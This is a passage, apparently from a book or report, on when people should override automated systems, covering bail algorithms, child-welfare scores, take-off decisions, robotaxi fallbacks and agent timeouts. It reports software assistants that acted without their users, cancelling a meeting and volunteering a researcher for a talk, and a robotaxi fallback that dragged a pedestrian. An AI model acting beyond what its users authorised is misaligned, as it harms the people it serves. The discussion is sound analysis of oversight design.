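De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied people who had to judge whether they needed to intervene, which participants in car takeover experiments don't usually have to do. They were call workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether the county should investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county introduced a statistical tool that gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child would end up living outside the home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", and call workers could drop the case only with a supervisor's approval.

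The county later discovered that a technical glitch had been giving the tool wrong inputs, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the resulting scores were nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions staff had made, using 11,802 cases in which the call worker had a real choice.

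Staff overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, in 43% of the cases that had it by mistake, compared with 34% of all cases with the label. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well. After the visits, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

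This is good evidence that people can detect some of a machine's errors in real work. The staff did not know that anyone would later check their decisions against corrected scores, and no researcher could ethically have planted the errors. But the call workers went along with more than half of the false mandatory labels. They also had the advantages of hearing the caller, being able to look up the records that the tool had misread, and having done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they could not separate the effects with their data.

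A data error found afterwards shows whether people relied on the machine less when its output was wrong, but not whether they reduced harm. The corrected score is still a prediction, and a family wrongly given a mandatory label might have needed a visit because of factors outside the tool's calculation. The glitch also tested only one kind of failure, scores based on missing records. Staff who can correct those scores may be no better than the tool when the records are right but its prediction is wrong.

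### The outcome nobody sees

To find out whether overrides reduce harm, researchers need to know what would have happened without them. Bail decisions show how hard this can be. The court can see whether a defendant misses his hearing or is arrested again only if the judge releases him before trial.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants. A judge releases 90 and detains the other ten because of something in their files that the algorithm doesn't use. Nine of the 90 then commit misconduct. Someone who looks only at the released defendants will conclude that following the algorithm would have produced a 10% misconduct rate. But if six of the ten detained defendants would also have committed misconduct, the rate would have been 15%. The better the judge is at picking out dangerous defendants, the more this method underestimates the harm of following the algorithm.

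Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, worked around this problem in a study of a large city on the US east coast. Their data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention, and the judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

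The method works because the court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone whose risk score was below a certain cutoff. The misconduct rate among those defendants is close to what the algorithm would have produced by releasing everyone below that cutoff. To estimate the rate if everyone below the cutoff were released, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to 100%. Repeating this for many cutoffs let them estimate how the algorithm would have done at any release rate. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so lenient judges would not look worse just because they released more people.

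The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues published the final version in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same main findings.

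This result depends mostly on random assignment. Without it, Angelova and colleagues could only have made extreme assumptions about what the detained defendants would have done if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm would be 98% if none of those defendants would have committed misconduct, and 0% if all of them would have.

The better judges resembled the others in demographics, politics and experience, though far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They also overrode the algorithm about as often, and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used private information, meaning facts in the file that the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent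 offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges placed more on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

The study assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law there requires. It also assumes that the extended lines are accurate, although other ways of drawing them gave similar results. A bigger concern in applying the results to other settings is that these judges had little information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing itself lasted less than five minutes. A shuttle supervisor who can see a child standing next to the lorry may have much more information that the software lacks.

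The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify the best ones and let only them override. Override rates can't identify them either, partly because the rates depend on the consequences a person might face for overriding. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly, she thinks, by changing the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. Likewise, a supervisor who rarely overrides a machine may agree with it or may just want to avoid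 blame.

### Experiments with merchants

A company can avoid the missing-outcome problem by allowing overrides for some decisions and not for others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment that did this at a retailer of replacement car parts. Overall, merchants who could override the company's decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining ones.

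A later experiment at a spare-parts chain had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants' adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone. These merchants changed the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, which then calculated how much to stock. Correcting an input may be a better way to use what a person knows than replacing the machine's decision. For the shuttle, this would mean telling the software that the lorry has broken down and letting it plan the pass. But the experiments may have differed in other ways, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this.

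The gains also vary widely between products. *Web Appendix to "Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs"*, by Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, covers 24 merchants and 17,476 products and attributes 97% of the net gain to the top-earning fifth of products. Adjustments slightly reduced profits across much of the lower-earning half. They improved forecasts most for growing products, where the average squared error fell from 5.98 to 2.35. For established products, it barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.25. A growing product's past sales are a poor guide to its future sales, so we would expect a merchant's knowledge to be most useful there.

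The appendix also works out when such knowledge is good enough. Let ε be the error in the algorithm's forecast and η the change the merchant makes to it. After the change, the variance of the error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The covariance, cov(ε, η), is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The merchant's changes reduce the scatter only if

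cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η).

In the experiment, the merchants' changes added a variance of 2,361. The covariance was −2,065 and counts twice, so the total fell by about 1,770 and the forecasts improved. If the covariance had been −1,000, the total would have risen by 361. The merchants would still have moved forecasts in the right direction on average, but they would have made them less accurate overall. A supervisor can also know something useful about the street and still do harm by overriding, if she acts on it too roughly or too often.

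Experiments like these measure the effect of allowing overrides across many decisions, so they can't establish whether a merchant was right about a particular brake pad. Simulation replay, which Schwall and colleagues used on Waymo's test cars, comes closer to judging single cases. But each replay starts from a takeover, so researchers can use it to find wrong overrides but not missed ones. To find a missed override, they would have to simulate what the person would have done, without assuming an ideal driver.

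### Giving a person the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which a person saw an AI system's suggestion and then made the final decision. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of the AI systems were not generative ones, such as chatbots, which have since become common.

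Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. The effect sizes in the table are values of Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A negative value means the combination did worse.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
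|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Combination compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The 2026 figures warrant some caution. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so the −0.35 is based on a small part of the data. In both reviews, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor prediction for any particular workplace.

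When a person makes the final decision, these experiments let us measure the net effect of her overrides. If she accepted every suggestion, she and the AI together would score the same as the AI alone, so any difference is the share of cases her overrides corrected minus the share they spoiled. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the combination 69%, so the overrides spoiled four more cases in every hundred than they corrected. The same researchers also asked people to classify pictures of birds. The AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%, so the overrides corrected 17 more cases in every hundred than they spoiled.

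The 2024 review found this difference across its whole sample. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If that is right, letting someone override a machine becomes less useful as the machine overtakes them at the task, and eventually their overrides do more harm than good.

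That conclusion applies to the way people override systems now. The 2024 review found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. In the 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with better results, but that analysis was exploratory and could not establish the cause.

Most of these experiments also measured accuracy, speed or quality, but an override decision depends on harm. Suppose a supervisor needlessly overrides ten routine manoeuvres, delaying the passengers by a minute each time, and prevents one head-on collision. Ten of her eleven overrides were wrong, but she should still have had the power to make them, because the collision would have done far more harm than the delays.

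### Why average human performance is the wrong input

The comparison in an override decision concerns one situation, and usually an odd one. Suppose the shuttle passes stopped vehicles thousands of times. Usually nothing is unusual, but occasionally there is thick fog or a police officer directing traffic by hand. With invented figures, in the same units as before, the expected harm per pass might be:

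| Situation | Share of passes | Machine | Human | Machine minus human (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Thick fog | 2.5% | 6.0 | 7.0 | −1.0 |
| Officer directing traffic | 2.5% | 6.0 | 1.5 | +4.5 |
| Average of all passes | 100% | 0.78 | 0.97 | −0.2 |

If the supervisor relied on the overall averages, she would never override, so she would let the shuttle misread the police officer even though taking over would have avoided an expected harm of 4.5.

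She can make an even bigger mistake by comparing figures from different rows. In fog, she may compare the machine's expected harm of 6.0 with her usual 0.97 and conclude that taking over would reduce the harm by about 5. It would actually add 1.0, because she can't see through the fog either. The machine's difficulty is a reason to override it only if the person doesn't share that difficulty.

Situations that are difficult for the machine are often difficult for people too. In one of the simulator experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Bainbridge describes a similar problem for plant operators, because the faults that make the automation fail also make the plant harder to control by hand.

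In other cases, the person has information the machine doesn't use. The child-welfare staff had the correct records when the tool had zeros, and the merchants' adjustments helped most with products whose sales were still growing. An average over all cases would have hidden both effects. The supervisor therefore needs to ask what makes this case difficult for the machine, and whether the same thing makes it difficult for her. Her disagreement with the machine may mean she has noticed something, but the weaker judges disagreed with their algorithm about as often as the better ones did.

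A record of past overrides is a better guide to how well people intervene than a record of ordinary driving, because it covers the kind of case in which people step in. It can still mislead a company that wants its supervisors to step in more often. The extra overrides will mostly come from cases the supervisors used to leave alone, where they were presumably less sure of themselves, so these overrides may turn out worse than past ones. This fits a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, in which the managers who most often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse hires.

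The record also has to come from people working under the same conditions. Call workers and merchants could look things up before they decided, and most drivers in takeover experiments had an alarm that signaled when to act. The shuttle's supervisor may have neither advantage. The company operating the shuttle would learn more from its own supervisors' vetoes and takeovers at blocked lanes. It would need to count cases involving fog and hand signals separately, even if that left only a few dozen.

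## When every option is dangerous

So far the shuttle's supervisor has mostly been choosing between letting it pass the lorry and driving it past herself. She may also be able to tell the shuttle to pass more slowly, keep it where it is, or hold it for a few seconds and look again. Each of these carries some risk, so she needs to estimate the expected harm of each.

Passing at half speed would make a head-on collision less severe but would keep the shuttle in the oncoming lane longer. If the harm of a collision falls from 150 to 65 and its probability doubles to 1 in 50, the slow pass has an expected harm of 1.3 from collisions and 0.5 from scraped mirrors, or 1.8 in total.

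If the shuttle stops, another vehicle may run into the back of it. In a quiet lane, the chance of a collision is 4% and its harm is 30, so the expected harm of stopping is 1.2. A collision on a fast road would be more violent. If its harm is 90 and its probability is still 4%, the expected harm of stopping there is 3.6.

| Option | Quiet lane | Fast road |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Pass slowly | 1.8 | 1.8 |
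| Attempt remote control | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Stop behind the lorry | 1.2 | 3.6 |

Stopping is the best option in the quiet lane and the worst on the fast road. A supervisor who thinks stopping is harmless will press the button in both places, and on the fast road that will raise the expected harm by 80%. With a 4% chance of a collision, stopping is the best choice only while the collision's harm is below 42.5, and above 50 it is worse than leaving the shuttle alone. For simplicity, the table uses the same danger figures for passing on both roads, but faster oncoming traffic would raise those figures too.

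In the quiet lane, attempting remote control has a lower expected harm than the machine's plan, but stopping is better still.

The table has no separate row for delay because a shuttle that waits ten seconds is stopped for that time, and the supervisor still has to choose one of the other options afterwards.

### Rejecting a take-off

Airline pilots face a similar choice when something goes wrong during the take-off run. They can brake on the remaining runway or take a possibly damaged aircraft into the air. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with factors such as the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway. If an engine fails below V1, the standard rule is to stop. At or above V1, the rule is to continue, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

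The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* estimates that pilots of Western-built jets had rejected about 143,000 take-offs by the end of 2003. In 97 of these, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and the accidents killed more than 400 people. That is about one overrun for every 1,500 rejected take-offs, but the risk depends heavily on speed. Pilots began more than 75% of rejections at 80 knots or less, and these almost never led to an accident. About 2% began above 120 knots, and these accounted for most of the overruns. If they accounted for all 97, about one in 30 of them ended in an overrun.

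Many of those pilots would have done better to continue. In 55% of the overruns they began stopping above V1, and in about 52% the aircraft could have flown. In one case, the copilot's side window came open four knots above V1. The crew rejected the take-off, and the aircraft hit a blast fence, tore open its left wing and caught fire.

Continuing can also be fatal if the aircraft can't fly, but the FAA found virtually no commercial flight where this happened after the crew chose to continue. Reports outside the airline rarely mention crews who continue with a burst tyre and land normally, so the published cases probably make continuing look more dangerous than it is. Still, OPSGROUP's *Rejected take-offs aren’t new* gives the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as a case where the crew was right to reject the take-off above V1.

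### Inagaki's model

*Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) develops a probability model to work out who should make this decision. In the model, an engine-failure warning, which may be false, goes off during the take-off run. The pilot may judge the warning to be real, judge it to be false, or hesitate. If the pilot hesitates, a "trustful" pilot then assumes that the engine has failed, and a "distrustful" one assumes that it is working. The alternative is an automated system that makes the decision and carries it out.

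The model includes three kinds of loss:

- An incorrect decision to continue leads to an emergency landing, after the crew have dumped fuel to make the aircraft light enough to land.
- An incorrect decision to stop leads to an unnecessary rejected take-off.
- Stopping too late leads to an overrun.

A wrong decision to continue therefore costs an emergency landing in this model and not a crash. Inagaki compares the expected loss for the two kinds of pilot and the automated system, given that a warning has gone off. The result depends on the aircraft's speed at the time:

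| When the warning comes | Who can start stopping by V1 | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot and automation | Pilot |
| Near V1 | Automation, and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Automation only | Depends on the situation |
| Too close to V1 for anyone to react | Nobody | Automation |

Far below V1, in the first row, a pilot has time to recognise a false warning that the automation would obey. In the last row, continuing the takeoff is right whether the warning is true or false, and the automation will always continue, but a pilot may brake. Neither full automation nor always leaving the decision to the pilot therefore works at every speed, so Inagaki concludes that authority should pass between them as the aircraft accelerates. The distrustful pilot does at least as well as the trustful one at every speed, so a pilot who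 can't decide whether the engine has failed should continue.

In the middle rows, the answer depends partly on how reliable the warning is. Suppose it comes almost at V1, when only the automation can stop in time. Let an unnecessary stop have a harm of 4, an emergency landing 5 and an overrun 100, and count a timely stop for a real failure as harmless. The automation stops at every warning. The pilot usually continues but has a 2% chance of braking too late. These invented figures give the following expected harms:

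| Share of warnings that are real | Automation | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.4 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The automation does better if more than about 22% of warnings are real. Below that, it stops too many healthy aircraft.

Part of the pilot's difficulty comes from the display. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the warning, assess it, decide, and begin to stop. They also have to interpret the message "Engine failure", which means they should stop if it appears before V1 and continue if it appears after. If the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead, the pilot's expected loss in the last row would equal the automation's, and the pilot could keep authority throughout.

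Inagaki and his colleagues tested this in a flight simulator. The clearer message helped people decide correctly, but some of those with full authority still overran the runway. No one overran it when the computer could take over and continue the take-off, which is unsurprising because the computer took over when it calculated that a person could no longer start braking by V1. The overruns despite the clearer message are better evidence that some pilots will try to stop when they shouldn't.

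Aircraft designers already delay some warnings until after the most dangerous time to react to them. On some aircraft, for example, the fire bell stays silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1, the takeoff decision speed.

The model's conclusion about the final moments depends on the aircraft being able to fly. Given the FAA's findings, that is a reasonable assumption for a single engine failure. But only about a fifth of the 97 overruns began with an engine failure or an engine warning. The others began with problems such as burst tyres, strange noises and vibrations. An automated system would need reliable information about those too before it could safely take the decision away from the pilot.

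### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

In October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit the pedestrian. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that after a collision, the company's cars would either pull over out of traffic or stay where they were, depending on factors such as the location and apparent severity of the impact. The software mistook this impact for a side collision and wrongly pulled over with the pedestrian underneath the car.

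In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next from reports that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph and stopped only because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software detected as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

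Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear the scene on a slightly delayed feed. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after the impact, so they had only about four seconds in which an override could have helped. That was too little time to rely on a human to correct the fallback once it had begun.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving. He suggests its designers may have chosen otherwise because robotaxis had already drawn criticism for blocking traffic. Pulling over would normally reduce that obstruction, but it was the wrong response with a person under the car. The sensors also had a poor view of the area close to the car, so the software had to choose a fallback when its information was worst. Cruise responded with a software update that would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

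Reports of such cases can also make a fallback look safer than it is. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, two of Cruise's crash reports left out the dragging. Anyone using those reports to estimate the harm of pulling over would have missed the most serious injury it caused.

### When a whole fleet stops

Staying put was the safer fallback in the Cruise crash, but it can do harm when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that these requests came in fast enough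 to create a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion in some cases.

A confirmation request causes little delay when only one car makes it, but a backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. A hypothetical control room that can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 40 would have 200 cars waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them would wait another ten. Stopped cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, pointed to images of robotaxis doing this, which might mean that staff had to move them in a particular order. The expected harm of stopping one car therefore depends on how many others are stopping at the same time.

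The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reported almost 1,600 Waymo stoppages. Dividing this by the 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate, because some of the stoppages may not have been at dark signals. The count also doesn't measure harm, which depends on where each car stopped and for how long.

Some of the stopped cars blocked emergency crews. Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports that the mayor, while handling the outage, texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. At a hearing covered in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, an official said that city dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that in at least one case emergency personnel had spent 53 minutes on hold, unable to reach anyone who could override the stop.

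Waymo eventually paused its service and told the cars to pull over and park, so that it could bring them back to depots in waves. It has since begun giving them more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the harm from stopping, but it may allow more mistakes at the junctions. To tell whether the change reduces harm overall, Waymo would need to know how often confirmation requests had prevented dangerous crossings.

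### Stopping software halfway through

Stopping a software agent partway through a task can leave the work in a worse state than either not starting or finishing. For example, if a supervisor halts an agent while it is moving a shop's customer accounts to a new database, some accounts will be in the new database and some in the old one. If the website reads only one of them, some customers can't log in. If both stay in use, the copies begin to differ, and somebody later has to decide which address or balance is correct.

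The harm can be easier to estimate for a payment run. Suppose an agent has to pay £1,000 to each of 500 suppliers. After 200 payments, the supervisor discovers that about 2% of the bank details on the agent's list are wrong. If the agent continues, about six of the remaining 300 payments will probably go to the wrong account. If the company recovers only half of that money, the expected loss is about £3,000.

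Stopping the agent avoids this loss but makes 300 payments late, which might cost £5 each, or £1,500. There is also a chance that someone will restart the run from the top and pay the first 200 suppliers twice. That would send out an extra £200,000, and the company would lose £10,000 if it failed to recover 5% of it. The total depends on how likely the restart error is:

| Choice | Chance of paying twice | Expected loss |
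|---|---|---|
| Continue | – | £3,000 |
| Stop, with no record of completed payments | 30% | £4,500 |
| Stop, with a list of completed payments | 10% | £2,500 |
| Stop, with software that blocks duplicates | 0% | £1,500 |

The agent makes the same mistake in every row, but whether the supervisor should stop it depends on records and safeguards that somebody had to set up before the run began.

Rollback, or returning the system to its earlier state, can further reduce the harm of stopping. Many databases let a program group its changes into a transaction, so all of them take effect or none do. If the supervisor halts the agent before the transaction is complete, the database discards the unfinished changes, and the main loss is the time spent on them. Restoring a recent backup can similarly undo a longer migration, as long as nobody has added new data since the backup was made.

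Rollback works less well once the changes have had effects outside the system. Restoring a database does not bring back money that has reached another bank or unsend an email to 10,000 customers. The company can ask for a refund or send a correction, but both take effort and may fail. Deleting the record of a payment without recovering the money would make things worse, because the supplier would look unpaid.

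There may also be a point in the work after which finishing is safer than stopping, much like V1. In a migration, this may be when customers start using the new database. Before then, the supervisor can abandon the copy and leave everyone on the old database. Afterwards, going back may lose the orders customers have placed since the switch. If she spots a problem at that stage, it may be better to let the agent finish the current batch and then stop, as long as that batch isn't causing the damage. She has more chances to do this when the agent works in small batches.

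### A rare catastrophe or many small losses

Two options can have the same expected harm even though one risks a catastrophe and the other only small losses. A 1 in 5 chance of a harm of 5 has an expected harm of 1, and so does a 1 in 1,000 chance of a harm of 1,000, but many people would prefer the first.

Robotaxi companies face this kind of choice after every minor collision. Leaving the car in place will often block a lane, which is a small loss, but having it pull over may occasionally cause much greater harm. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that, with the flawed software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

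One way to give catastrophes extra weight is to raise each harm to a power slightly above 1 before multiplying it by its probability. The rare catastrophe and the frequent small loss score the same with a power of 1, but with a power of 1.2 the catastrophe scores about 4.0 and the small loss about 1.4.

There are good reasons to do this when someone couldn't recover from the loss. A small company that loses all its customers' data may close, and then it can't benefit from a choice that works well on average. Cruise is a more complicated example. California suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and the company later cut 24% of its staff. But Koopman thinks Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging did more to shut it down than the crash did.

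Uncertainty is a weaker reason for adding extra weight. Estimates for rare events are often poor, and Cruise's estimate spans a tenfold range even after three weeks of running simulations and reviewing driving data. But averaging already partly accounts for this. If the true rate is equally likely to be once every 10 million miles or once every 100 million, the average is about once every 18 million, which is much closer to the worse figure. Adding extra weight because the estimate is uncertain could count the same worry twice.

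The main argument against extra weight is that it leads to more harm overall. With a power of 1.2, the supervisor should accept a 57% chance of the small harm to avoid the 1 in 1,000 chance of the large one. That choice raises the expected harm from 1.0 to about 2.9. Across a fleet that makes the same choice millions of times, the small harms would total nearly three times the harm of the catastrophes they prevented.

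For repeated decisions like these, plain expected harm is usually the better measure, as long as the figure for a catastrophe includes its wider effects, such as overwhelmed hospitals. Extra weight makes more sense for a loss that would leave nobody able to carry on.

Some people prefer a fixed limit, such as rejecting any option with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. This is easy to explain and check, but it fails when every option exceeds the limit. The supervisor would have to reject stopping the shuttle, letting it continue and taking over, but one of these would still happen.

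### Moving risk from passengers to bystanders

An override can also change who is in danger. If the shuttle stops behind the lorry, its passengers and the driver behind them bear most of the risk, while passing the lorry shifts some of it to people in oncoming cars. The Cruise car had nobody on board when it crashed, so the pull-over endangered the pedestrian most. The FAA has pointed out that rejected take-offs have killed people on the ground as well as passengers.

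One could give harm to bystanders more weight than harm to passengers, because bystanders didn't agree to the risk and get little in return. Passengers chose to board, and the vehicle protects them. A company also has a commercial reason to favour its customers, and a higher weight for bystanders could counteract that.

Equal weights for injuries to passengers and bystanders seem the better starting point, since a broken leg is as bad for either. If injuries to bystanders count double, the supervisor should accept almost two passenger injuries, on average, to prevent one equally severe injury to a bystander. Consent doesn't clearly separate the groups either, because a passenger may have no other way to get to work, and an oncoming driver has also chosen to use the road. A company that regularly moves risk onto people outside its vehicles should still have to justify doing so.

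In practice, people are more likely to leave bystanders out of the calculation than to give them the wrong weight. The supervisor's screens show the shuttle and the road around it, but not an ambulance three streets away. Suppose 1 in 200 stops in the quiet lane delays an ambulance, with an average harm of 150 to the patient. This raises the expected harm of stopping by 0.75, from 1.2 to 1.95. Attempting remote control, at 1.7, is then the better option, even though harm to the patient is weighted the same as harm to anyone else.

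## Deciding before a deadline

The shuttle's supervisor may have only a few seconds to choose, and she may be looking at another screen when the shuttle reaches the lorry. The shuttle's software can prompt her to decide whether to pass. It then needs a rule for how long to wait and what to do if she doesn't answer.

### An office assistant that acted too soon

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) worked on this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* after it had disrupted their own office. Their research group at the University of Southern California used software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch. Each assistant learned from its user's past answers which decisions to leave to the user.

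In the first version, an assistant asked its user whether he would attend a meeting and waited indefinitely for the answer while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the assistant decide by itself after five minutes without an answer. One assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

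The time limit did not depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do or how long the user was likely to take to answer. Users at their desks answered in about five minutes on average, but those with only a handheld device took about an hour. If answers arrive at a constant rate, 63% of the first group would reply within five minutes and only 8% of the second. For users with only a handheld device, asking first was therefore almost the same as letting the assistant guess.

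### Asking, then acting alone

The model that Scerri and colleagues built to replace the fixed limit has four parts:

- Decision quality: how good a decision by the person or the machine is likely to be, allowing for the chance and cost of mistakes.
- Response probability: the chance that the person answers by a given time.
- Waiting cost: the total loss from having no decision yet.
- Actions that buy time, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. These have a cost of their own but make further waiting cheaper.

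Suppose the machine asks the human and acts alone if there is no answer after time T. Let P(t) describe how likely an answer is to arrive at each moment, W(t) the waiting cost up to then, and Q the quality of a decision by the human (H) or the machine (M). The expected utility, for which higher is better, is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [Q_M(T) − W(T)] × ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt.

The first part covers answers that arrive by the deadline, T. Each contributes the quality of the human's decision minus the loss from waiting for it, weighted by its probability. The second part is the probability of no answer by T multiplied by the value of the machine's own decision at that point. The machine acts immediately if T is zero and waits indefinitely if T is infinite.

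In one office case, a small meeting with the user at his desk, the model gave an expected utility of 14.8 for deciding without him, −277 for waiting indefinitely and 41.9 for asking and then acting. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first had no higher expected utility than acting alone. The size of the −277 figure means little, because Scerri and colleagues assumed that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which makes indefinite waiting look extremely bad.

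### When to stop waiting

Suppose that in the shuttle example the expected harm is again 2.0 for the machine's plan and 1.0 for an action chosen by the supervisor, but the takeover itself now adds no harm. She reaches an answer at a constant rate of 0.2 per second, so she takes five seconds on average.

If the software waits one more instant, it may receive an answer that reduces the harm by 1.0. It also pays for the delay, because traffic builds up and the gap in the oncoming lane closes. Waiting is worthwhile while

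response rate × gain from an answer > waiting cost per second.

The left side is 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.2. If the harm per second of waiting is 0.05t after t seconds, the two sides are equal at t = 4, so the software should stop waiting after four seconds and act alone.

By then there is a 55% chance that the supervisor has answered. The decision itself contributes 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 2.0 = 1.45 to the expected harm, and the waiting adds 0.24 on average. The total is 1.69, compared with 2.0 for acting at once. Other time limits do worse:

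| Time limit | Chance of an answer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0% | 2.00 |
| 2 seconds | 33% | 1.75 |
| 4 seconds | 55% | 1.69 |
| 8 seconds | 80% | 1.80 |
| 15 seconds | 95% | 2.05 |
| No limit | 100% | 2.25 |

With no limit, the shuttle always gets the better decision but does more harm than if it had never asked.

The limit exists only because each second of waiting does more harm than the last. If the harm stayed at 0.1 per second, waiting would be as worthwhile in the hundredth second as in the first, and the software should wait as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that was right to ask should not take the decision back if the response rate is constant and the harm per second of waiting doesn't rise.

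However, a constant response rate is often unrealistic. A supervisor who hasn't answered after ten seconds may not have seen the prompt, and this becomes more likely the longer the silence lasts. If there is a 30% chance that the prompt never reached the supervisor, the software should stop waiting after about 2.4 seconds instead of 4.

A supervisor can use the same rule when waiting for a machine to recover on its own. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, a 2026 study of people supervising an exploring robot, one participant said he waited 10–20 seconds when the robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time. Waiting is sensible as long as the robot's chance of recovering in the next second, multiplied by the benefit of leaving it alone, exceeds the harm of another second against the wall.

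### Rushed answers

The four-second limit assumes that the supervisor chooses equally well whether she answers after one second or six. The takeover experiments showed that people with little time respond fast but tend to overreact.

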